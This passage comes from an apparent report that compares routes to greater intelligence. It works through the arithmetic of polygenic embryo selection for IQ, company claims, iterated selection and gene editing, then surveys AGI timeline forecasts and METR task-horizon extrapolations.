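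That plan depends on the rules carrying over from small animals to people, which nobody can check until there is a working emulation of at least one small animal. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, by the report's estimate, so more money and staff could speed up progress considerably. Partial success could also be useful. If researchers learned how the cortex learns before they could copy a person's memories, they could use the method to build a new kind of AI, which would be a version of the machine route rather than human enhancement.

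## What population genetics says about raising intelligence

Genetic enhancement starts from the genetic differences between people, some of which affect how well they do on intelligence tests. Parents can now pay a company to compare their IVF embryos on these differences. Choosing an embryo this way might raise the child's IQ by several points. Much larger gains would need laboratory methods that nobody has made work in humans.

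### How researchers build a polygenic score

Human genomes are almost identical, but at millions of places some people carry one chemical letter of DNA and others carry another. In a genome-wide association study, researchers look for places where this difference correlates with a difference in some trait. They collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. Everyone has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, because each parent passes on one set of chromosomes. The researchers calculate how much the average result changes with each extra copy, after adjusting for age, sex and ancestry. They repeat this for every variant and require very strong evidence, because a million comparisons would otherwise produce many flukes.

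The effects are tiny. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo editing*, notes that the strongest variant in one 2015 study was worth just under half an IQ point. A polygenic score adds many such effects together:

$$S = \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

- $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that a person carries.
- $\beta_j$ is the estimated effect of one copy.

For example, two copies of a variant worth 0.3 points and one copy of a variant worth 0.2 add up to 0.8 points.

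Researchers judge a polygenic score by how much of the variation in a trait it explains among people who weren't in the original study. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimates this share at about 5% for intelligence and 25% for height. Many surveys record how long people stayed in school but few include an intelligence test, so researchers often study schooling instead. Increasing the sample from about 300,000 people to 1.1 million raised the share of variation in schooling that the score explained from 3.2% to 11%. Many of the same variants affect schooling and intelligence, but a score for schooling probably also reflects other traits, such as persistence.

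### Why scores weaken between siblings

A couple choosing an embryo needs to know how their own potential children differ, but polygenic scores predict differences between siblings less accurately than differences between strangers. Siblings get their genes from the same two parents, so only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings.

Scores also pick up effects that don't come from a child's own genes. If a variant is common in a region with good schools, it will predict high test results even if it does nothing in the brain. Parents' genes can also affect children through the home. A mother whose genes helped her stay in education may read more to all her children, including those who didn't inherit those variants. Comparing siblings removes most of these effects, because they grew up in the same home and chance determined which of their parents' variants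 each inherited.

Polygenic scores for intelligence rely more on differences between families than scores for physical traits do. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* found that these differences accounted for about half of the scores' predictive power for mental and educational traits. Scores for height and body mass index lost less predictive power when siblings were compared. Researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, report a smaller loss for their newer intelligence score, whose association with test results was nearly nine tenths as strong among siblings as in the population.

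### The best of ten embryos

The average gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is

$$\text{gain} = i_n \times r \times \sigma_s$$

- $i_n$ is the expected rank advantage of the best of $n$ embryos, in standard deviations above their average. For ten embryos it is 1.54.
- $r$ is the accuracy of the score among siblings, meaning its correlation with their true genetic values for intelligence. A perfect score would have an accuracy of 1.
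- $\sigma_s$ is the spread of those genetic values among siblings, in IQ points.

The genetic spread in IQ among siblings depends on how much of the variance in IQ genes explain. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, so its variance is 225. If genes account for half of that variance, they contribute 112.5. Half of this, 56.25, lies between siblings, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points.

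With perfect knowledge, choosing the best of ten embryos would therefore gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) made this estimate famous. With an accuracy of 0.3, the gain would be 3.5 points. The 2019 scores were roughly that accurate, since they explained 5% of the variation in IQ, which is a tenth of the half that is genetic, and the square root of a tenth is 0.32.

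| Embryos | Rank advantage | Gain at accuracy 0.3 | Gain at accuracy 0.62 | Gain with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 18.8 |

(The 0.62 column matches what one company now claims for its score.)

Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain, and few couples have many. Karavani and colleagues give five as the typical number of usable embryos from one round of IVF, and Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026), citing The Economist, says that many couples get only two or three. The chosen embryo may also fail to implant. The second best of ten embryos is 1.0 standard deviation above average, so using it instead would cut a gain of 7.2 points to 4.7.

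Karavani and colleagues checked the formula's predictions by simulating embryos from the genomes of real adults. The average gain was about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten, close to the 2.6 and 3.5 that the formula gives at an accuracy of 0.3. They also showed how uncertain the result is for any one family. In an example with average parents and a polygenic score much more accurate than the one they had, the selected child had an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of falling below the population average.

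Nobody could test embryo selection on embryos that had grown into adults, so one study looked at height in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of the families, and was shorter than the family's average in five.

The other large uncertainty is the 50% share attributed to genes. Common variants, the only ones that standard scores capture well, explain less than all genes together. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, used a 14% estimate from a sibling study and got a ceiling of 6 points from ten embryos. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used 33% and got 9 points. Both results come from the same formula as the 11.5 points, so they differ almost entirely because of the share assumed.

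Gusev's 14% may be too low. According to *Sasha Gusev*, a collection of posts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the preprint *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* found that the sibling study had filled in missing genetic data with a method unsuited to siblings. Once this was corrected, the results for intelligence looked much more like those for height. Noisy tests also lower such estimates, which matters for the companies' claims.

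### What the companies are selling

Herasight, Nucleus Genomics, Orchid and Genomic Prediction sell polygenic embryo screening, though not all screen for intelligence. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes Herasight's tests for health risks, height, longevity and IQ. In September 2026, Nucleus announced a model that its founder said "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

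That number is the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's own white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at half that, about 7 points, with ten embryos and about 5 points with five. Gusev had objected to top-to-bottom comparisons before this launch, because no couple would otherwise deliberately choose the lowest-scoring embryo.

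The 7 points do follow from the accuracy Nucleus claims. The company says its score explains about 19% of the differences in ability between siblings, which corresponds to the 0.62 column in the table. Herasight's claim is similar. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint on its score, estimates an association of 0.448 between siblings' scores and their underlying ability, which works out to 7.3 points from ten embryos.

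These claims are surprisingly high. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues expected a gain of 7 points only after researchers had studied about ten million people, and Nucleus trained its intelligence score on data from about 500,000. Better statistics and data on related traits could explain some of the difference. A correction for noise explains another part. Both companies tested their scores on UK Biobank, a British health study whose reasoning test has 13 questions and a two-minute limit. Results from such a short test are inaccurate for many people, which makes any real association look weaker. Before the correction, Herasight's association in that sample was about 0.36, which would mean a gain of 5.8 points from choosing among ten embryos.

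Correcting for noise is legitimate, because a child's ability doesn't depend on how accurately a test measures it. The correction also removes most of the conflict with Gusev's ceiling of 6 points, which he calculated for test results. But the size of the correction is an estimate, and companies that sell the scores produced both sets of figures. Researchers with no stake in the product should try to reproduce them. No study has followed children selected as embryos for intelligence into adulthood, and *Foretelling the Future* (a 2025 review) reports that most data on polygenic embryo screening still come from modelling.

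An average gain of 7 points also doesn't mean that the score can reliably identify the brightest embryo. If the score explains 19% of the differences between siblings, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen siblings will be the more intelligent one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, raised this problem in September 2026, when it recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

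The scores are also less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, because most participants in the original studies had European ancestry. In a sample of African American children, the correlation for Herasight's score was 64% as large as in people of European ancestry. If the gain shrank in proportion, it would fall from 7.3 points to 4.7.

Couples who already need IVF could get the score without further treatment, though they might have to pass over an embryo that looked healthier in other ways. But *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) describes companies marketing embryo selection to people who have no medical need for IVF. These people would take on the cost, discomfort and risks of IVF for a gain they could never see in their own child. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic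 embryo screening was unproven and that clinics shouldn't use it yet.

American law lets clinics select embryos for IQ. British clinics can't, because the law there allows embryo screening only to prevent serious disease, according to *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*.

Even a real gain of 7 points wouldn't take many families beyond the existing human range. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ and nothing else about the parents matters, two parents with IQs of 145 will have children who average about 122. The children's average is lower because part of what made the parents exceptional was luck or environment. Choosing the best of ten embryos would raise it to about 130, still well below either parent.

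### Repeated selection

Animal breeders get large changes by selecting repeatedly. In people, each round would normally take a generation, so Bostrom's iterated embryo selection would do the rounds in a laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom thought ordinary embryo selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, but that eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make very large changes possible.

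A laboratory would take the following steps:

1. Create embryos from several couples and keep the ones with the highest scores.
2. Grow stem cells from those embryos.
3. Turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm.
4. Fertilise the eggs, score the new embryos and start again.
5. After the last round, implant one embryo.

At the accuracy Nucleus claims, five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add 36 points (5 × 7.2), and ten rounds would add 72. These are upper estimates because the gain per round would shrink. Useful variants gradually become universal among the embryos, which leaves less variation to select from. Each round also reshuffles the DNA, so the variants used in the score are less often inherited with the ones that cause the differences, and the score becomes less accurate. The laboratory would also need founders from many families, because crossing the descendants of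 a single couple would bring harmful recessive variants together.

Researchers have done the hardest step in mice. In 2016, Hikabe and colleagues grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory. Only a few per cent of the resulting embryos survived to birth, but some became healthy, fertile mice. In 2018, Yamashiro and colleagues turned human stem cells into very early precursors of eggs, which can't yet be fertilised.

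A team in Oregon tried a different approach in 2025, putting the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and getting the resulting cells to discard about half their chromosomes. After fertilisation, about 9% of the embryos reached the stage at which a clinic might transfer them, but all the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. There seems to be no published example of several full rounds of selection, even in mice.

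*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, which favours this kind of work, describes a version without embryos. A laboratory would put cells through meiosis, the division that shuffles and halves the chromosomes, then select some of the resulting cells and fuse them. The essay estimates that this would take a few months and cost very roughly $100,000, if someone first discovers how to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in culture.

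It considers the main bottleneck to be getting the right chemical marks on the DNA of eggs and sperm. These marks control which genes are active in the embryo. Cells that have spent months in culture often have the wrong ones, and an embryo with the wrong marks may die or develop a serious disorder even if its score is good. Scientists don't fully understand which marks a healthy embryo needs or how to restore them.

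British law lets clinics use only eggs and sperm that come from a person's ovaries or testes, which rules out laboratory-grown ones. The United States has no similar federal ban, but a clinic would almost certainly need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to try them in people.

### Editing many variants

Gene editing could avoid the rounds of selection by changing the variants directly. Branwen calculated that correcting the single strongest variant would have gained about as much as choosing among a whole batch of embryos, because the best genetic scores for predicting intelligence were so weak when he wrote. Unlike selection, editing could also introduce variants that neither parent carries.

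The most detailed published case concerns disease. In a 2025 analysis in *Nature*, Visscher and colleagues calculated that editing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and major depression. They expected the technology to become feasible within three decades and called their own proposal speculative. In the same journal, Carmi, Greely and Mitchell replied that editing embryos against disease was unsafe and unproven. (Shai Carmi also led the 2019 study of embryo selection.)

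Intelligence would be a harder target than most of those diseases. A few variants have large effects on Alzheimer's disease or cholesterol, so a few edits could make a large difference. Even the strongest common variants for intelligence change IQ by half a point or less, so a gain of 20 points might take a hundred edits or more.

Gene editing would also require knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. DNA passes from parent to child in long blocks, so a variant with no effect on intelligence can still predict it because it is usually inherited with a nearby variant that has an effect. This matters little when choosing an embryo, which inherits the whole block, but editing the variant with no effect achieves nothing. If a laboratory made 100 edits that would each add 0.2 points when they hit the right variant, the total gain would be 20 points if they all did, but only 4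 if one in five did.

The risk of damage also grows with the number of edits. If each edit has a 1% chance of causing serious damage elsewhere in the genome, a hundred edits have a 63% chance of causing some. A laboratory could reduce this risk by editing many stem cells, reading their DNA and keeping one without such damage. It would then have to turn that cell into an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so large-scale editing may depend on the same unfinished technology as repeated selection.

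Scientists have already made dozens of edits at once in animals. In 2023, the company eGenesis and its partners described pigs intended as organ donors that had 69 edits. But 59 of those edits disabled nearly identical copies of a virus, so one guide molecule could find many of them. Intelligence variants are all different and would need separate guides. The best-known success in improving learning is a mouse strain from 1999 with extra copies of one gene for a brain receptor. The mice learned and remembered better, but later work found that they also reacted more strongly to lasting pain.

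The record of embryo editing in humans is short and bad. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The edits didn't reproduce the natural variant he was imitating, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In 2020, Zuccaro and colleagues tried to repair a blindness-causing mutation in human embryos and found that cutting the DNA often made the embryo lose part or all of a chromosome. Newer editors avoid much of this damage by changing single DNA letters without cutting through both strands, but nobody has shown that these editors can safely make a hundred different changes in a human embryo.

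The law is stricter on embryo editing than on embryo selection. A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for trials that would start such pregnancies. British law permits licensed research on edited embryos in their first 14 days but prohibits implanting them.

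Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also discusses "spell-checking", which *SRG 4* summarises as removing the mutations that every human genome contains. Many of these mutations are rare, so scores based on common variants miss them. Karavani and colleagues cite a family study in which rare variation accounted for more than half of the genetic differences in mental ability. A rare variant that breaks a gene is easier to recognise as a cause than a common one with a tiny effect. But each rare variant occurs in few people, so researchers need enormous samples to find out what it does.

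### Adding effects far outside the human range

Polygenic scores assume that the effects of variants add up. Suppose that 1,000 variants have equal effects and that half of all copies are the favourable version. Each person has 2,000 copies, so the average person has 1,000 favourable ones, with a standard deviation of about 22. Someone with all 2,000 would be nearly 45 standard deviations above average. If each standard deviation is worth 10.6 IQ points, the genetic spread used above, that person would in theory have an IQ of about 575.

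That is far above 195, roughly the point where IQ scores stop having a defined meaning. The calculation shows only that evolution hasn't used up the available variation, not what a brain with all 2,000 favourable copies would be like or whether it would work.

The *Overview* essay is less extreme but relies on the same assumption. It starts with a score that explains about one ninth of the variation in IQ, a correlation of one third. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations would then raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That correlation comes from comparing unrelated people. If the child's own genes accounted for only half of the explained variation, the gain would be about 35 points. With the accuracy Herasight reports for siblings, it would be 67 points. All these figures assume that the effect stays the same at scores nobody has ever had.

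Adding the effects of genetic variants works well within the observed range. When a reader of *SRG 4* objected that the effect of one variant depends on which others a person has, another replied that addition accounts for most of the genetic variation that researchers can measure. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall basketball player whose genetic score for height was more than 4 standard deviations above average, so the score was at least in the right direction at that extreme.

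Farm animals show that selection can go much further. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed under the same conditions. At eight weeks, the older breed weighed about 0.9 kg and the newer one 4.2 kg. Breeders took dozens of generations to get there, and could discard failures and adjust their methods in each one. They also produced birds with weak legs and heart problems. Karavani and colleagues point to similar health problems in dairy cattle selected for production. The chickens support the claim that small effects can add up far outside the original range, but their health problems give reason to be wary of attempting such a large change in a child in one step.

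A genetic variant's effect might change even under ordinary conditions. UK Biobank's volunteers were mostly born between the late 1930s and 1970, and a variant that helped children in the schools of that time may matter less today. Gusev cites studies in which genetic scores predicted education and test results less well among better-off people.

### What else would change

Most variants that affect the brain affect more than one trait. Gusev lists genetic correlations between intelligence and autism (0.21), anorexia (0.06) and conscientiousness (−0.25), so choosing embryos for intelligence would slightly raise the risk of autism and anorexia and slightly lower average conscientiousness. He estimates that choosing the embryo with the highest predicted education out of ten would make bipolar disorder about 1.4 times as likely. Because the disorder affects roughly one person in a hundred, the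 absolute increase would be small.

Some side effects may be good. In the Herasight preprint, siblings with higher scores reported better health, had less heart and metabolic disease, and earned more. Gusev doubts that intelligence itself improves health much, citing other genetic studies that found little or no effect on mortality after accounting for education.

Small genetic correlations between intelligence and other traits become important when the gain in intelligence is large. A gain of 50 IQ points is 4.7 times the genetic standard deviation of 10.6 points. Multiplying that by the genetic correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and autism gives an increase in genetic liability to autism of about one standard deviation. A laboratory could select against autism at the same time, though not against effects that nobody has measured, but this would reduce the gain in intelligence. Karavani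 and colleagues show that selecting equally for four unrelated traits halves the gain in each.

A higher test score might also reflect something narrower than intellect. Starting in the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats for how well they ran a particular maze, and within several generations nearly all of the "bright" line beat nearly all of the "dull" line. In 1949, Searle gave descendants of both lines a wide range of tests. The bright rats did better on some and worse on others, and their advantage seemed to come partly from being keener on food and less easily distracted.

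People's results on different mental tests are more closely related than that, and the new scores predict education and income as well as reasoning, so polygenic selection probably affects something broader than skill at one test. But the goal in the *Overview* essay is creativity, judgement and the ability to solve philosophical problems, with IQ as an imperfect stand-in for them. If IQ had a correlation of 0.5 with ability at original research, and the same relationship held for genetic changes, an increase of 50 IQ points (3.3 standard deviations) would raise research ability by about 1.7 standard deviations. An average child would then be better at research than about 95% of people, but still far short of the best alive.

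## Forecasts and schedules for the two routes

Published forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Forecasts for enhancing people are so scarce that anyone who wants a date has to estimate one from the steps involved.

### Four machine forecasts and their questions

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of AI experts and also superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers from that spring. Metaculus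 is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. The AI Futures Project is a small team known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the team's latest forecast, published on 10 November.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
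| AI Impacts | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One "weakly general" system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One general system passes four harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
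| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The two AI Impacts dates are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet the second date is 56 years after the first. AI Impacts asked when occupations would become *automatable*, not when employers would automate them. This counts against the explanation Sarma and colleagues give for a similar gap in the 2023 round, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the gap, although AI Impacts says the cause is unclear. Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same event differently can move the answer by 10 to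 15 years.

AI Impacts repeats its survey questions almost word for word, as its page on the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so the trend across rounds is more informative than any one date. The year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

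Only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited to the latest round replied, and AI Impacts thinks it heard from too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The answers also predate all the 2025 and 2026 results described earlier, so a survey taken today might well give an earlier date. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that even the 2023 respondents gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027.

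The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether and when most members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

Answers to indirect questions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report that presented one such answer as a plain probability. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. An expert could predict that share and still be almost certain that most panellists would not call progress rapid.

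Metaculus defines its tests in unusual detail. The weakly general system has to converse well enough to pass for human, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. The general system has to get through two hours of questioning, answer questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands. Although the general system has to do physical work, forecasters on Metaculus expect it 18 years before the institute's experts expect an AI that doesn't. Different definitions explain part of the disagreement over dates, but the two groups clearly also have different expectations of AI.

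A machine that passes the AI Futures Project's first milestone wouldn't necessarily be AGI, since it could surpass every AI researcher and still be a poor lawyer. The team assumes in its forecast that such a machine would quickly build something more general, and that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. AI Impacts similarly asked respondents to suppose that science continues without major disruption.

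A smaller poll from October 2026 found opinion more divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of 103 researchers thought AGI, defined as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed. Another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of the sample must have held that view while also thinking that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years.

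### The November revisions

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. If AI was responsible for 80% of the rise from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace, as METR guessed, the speed-up due to AI is

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeds up progress this much five months later. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress than anyone else on the team, put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of the forecast's authors thought 2027 likely.

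The calculation is very sensitive to its first input, 1.9. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives METR's 95% confidence interval for this figure as 1.5 to 2.8. METR's alternative estimates range from 1.1, at which AI speeds up progress by only 8%, to 2.9, at which progress is two and a half times as fast.

The team had previously moved its dates later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, which it published in April 2025. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. The dates aren't strictly comparable because the milestones differ. Still, a date that moves by years in both directions within 20 months isn't accurate to the nearest year, even though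 forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the latest change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks forecasters should have reacted sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before METR's report.

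People at the companies have given similar dates. The Random Archivist reports in *2027* that in October Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his preferred estimate for when AI will develop its own successors from 2028 to 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a target for its own staff, and companies often miss their targets.

### How earlier forecasts did

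| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Still open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999: machines will reach the human level | 2029 | Still open |
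| Elon Musk, 2017: people without disabilities will be able to use brain implants in eight to ten years | 2025 to 2027 | Unlikely to be met |

Simon, a founder of AI research, made his forecast without qualification, and it has still not come true four decades after its deadline. Good said only that his machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, so one failure doesn't prove his estimate was unreasonable. But nothing close to such a machine existed in 2000, which does count against his judgement.

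Vinge gave a definite window because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty. Vinge was right about the early end, since nothing of the kind happened before 2005. The later end will be hard to judge, because an AI that proves famous theorems but can't run a project without help exceeds people in some abilities but not in others.

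Vinge and Kurzweil both based their dates on the growth of computing power, which was easier to predict than machines' abilities. Most participants at the 1992 workshop Vinge described expected computers to match the brain's raw power between 2002 and 2032. By Carlsmith's central estimate of that power, 10¹⁵ operations per second, computers matched it in 2008, when IBM's Roadrunner reached that speed. As of 2026, people still disagree about whether any machine has matched the brain's abilities.

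Musk gave the forecast in the last row to the writer Tim Urban, and added that it depended on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. All publicly described Neuralink users have a serious illness or injury. Kurzweil also expects that during the 2030s people will connect their brains to computers through tiny robots in the bloodstream, but no such device exists.

Short-range forecasts about AI are easier to check, but their accuracy doesn't show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI examined how well people had predicted AI progress in 2025. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's test scores about as well as those who expected it later, even though the two groups' timelines differed by decades.

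The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also made forecasts that METR's data can test. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. METR has since reported that models are improving faster than that. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, as Claude Opus 4.6's was, its 80% horizon is already about four hours.

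The experts expected progress to slow after that. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave even odds of reaching that by 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

### A schedule for a month of work

A simple way to make a machine schedule is to extend METR's trend to a task that would take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. The number of doublings still needed from there was

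$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4$$

At four months per doubling, that takes about 14 months, and at seven months per doubling about 24. The result also depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Months per doubling | Working-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 | Spring 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 | Spring 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 3.6 | Spring 2027 |
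| About 2 hours, October 2026 (OpenAI's own research work) | 5 | Mid-2029 |

The last row uses the earlier rough estimate from the success rates OpenAI published for its own agents, and is probably the fairest guide to ordinary research work. All four rows assume a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon, a model that finishes month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive 13 months later at the fast rate and 23 months later at the slow one.

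A task that takes a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings away from 16 hours. AI would be able to do it in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in spring 2030 at the slower one. Naam complains that influential forecasts have AI doing tasks by 2027 that take people years. To get that result, a forecaster has to assume that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

That could happen if AI speeds up AI research enough. The doublings could also get longer if money for computing runs short, or if month-long work requires something that short tasks don't, such as learning from mistakes made three weeks earlier. The doubling time also depends on the test and how performance is measured. The Random Archivist describes a test of research judgement, TasteVal, on which AI performance doubled every three months by one measure and every 14.6 months by a stricter one. Clark cited progress of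 this kind when he changed his forecast.

Researchers will also find it harder to tell whether the trend is continuing. Having two people do each of fifty month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours of skilled work, or about eight person-years, so METR will probably have to estimate more of the task lengths instead of timing people. Even if the trend holds, a one-month horizon in software would not amount to AGI under any of the definitions that cover most or all intellectual tasks.

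Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for genetic enhancement, doubts that current AI is close to AGI. In an *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for such enhancement to help, he argues that AI systems are good mainly at tasks with plenty of human examples to learn from. In his view, they have copied the products of human thought without acquiring much of the ability that produced them. He also doesn't expect faster coding to speed up the most important research much, because coding isn't what holds it back.

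Recent proofs of open problems are some evidence against this argument, since nobody could have supplied an example of the answer. But the evidence that people still choose the direction of the work fits the argument fairly well. Benson-Tilsen's own project needs long timelines, which gives him a reason to hope for them, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Forecasts for emulation and enhancement

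No survey comparable to AI Impacts' exists for human enhancement. The best-known forecasts are for whole brain emulation. One widely repeated forecast, a 50% chance by 2064, appears to come from Anders Sandberg's 2014 paper *Monte Carlo Model of Brain Emulation Development*. Sandberg guessed when the computers, scanning methods and neuroscience would be ready, then had a computer draw many combinations of dates from those guesses. Emulation becomes possible only when all three are ready. The method shows how the uncertainties combine, but the 2064 date can't be more reliable than the guesses it is based on.

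Traders on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money, have put a 48% chance on brain emulation by 2039. Sandberg gives almost the same probability for a date 25 years later. Market prices are usually informative when traders can profit from correcting them, but few have much reason to correct this one, because anyone who thinks 48% is absurd would have to tie up a stake until 2039 to collect.

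For enhancement more broadly, the closest thing to a set of forecasts is a table comparing the methods, made by Benson-Tilsen, who also wrote *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He labels it a "table of made-up numbers" and repeats the warning several times. The numbers deserve only as much weight as one well-informed person's impressions.

His reasons for preferring some methods to others are more useful. He is aiming for people seven standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of 205, which only about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. That goal rules out most of the methods on the list. He dismisses drugs, brain training and today's implants as far too weak, and optimistically estimates that editing the genes of an adult's brain cells could add at most two or three standard deviations. He thinks changing the genes a child starts with is the approach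 that will work. Someone with a more modest goal, such as a few more excellent scientists, could reasonably rank the methods differently.

### A schedule for an enhanced researcher

An embryo selected today could become an adult researcher in 20 to 25 years. That is rather quick, since most scientists finish their doctorates in their late twenties. Stronger genetic methods would also need years of development before anyone could use them on an embryo.

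| Method | Ready for use | Adult researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a couple's IVF embryos | Now, though nobody has confirmed the gain | 2046 to 2051 |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | 2036, assuming ten years of development | 2056 to 2061 |
| Editing many variants at once | 2055, if it takes the full three decades that Visscher and colleagues allowed | 2075 to 2080 |

The ten years in the second row are only an illustration. Each extra year of development delays the final date by a year, and legal restrictions could delay it further. Mother Jones (2026) reports that every developed country prohibits or heavily restricts editing the genes of human embryos. The first row is the only one that doesn't require solving a laboratory problem, and it has the smallest gain, about 7 IQ points by the companies' own estimates.

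Methods for enhancing living adults avoid the twenty-year wait. A stimulant works within hours, and someone can start using an AI tool the same day. But drugs and memory training produced only small gains in trials, and the gains from AI tools come from the machine route.

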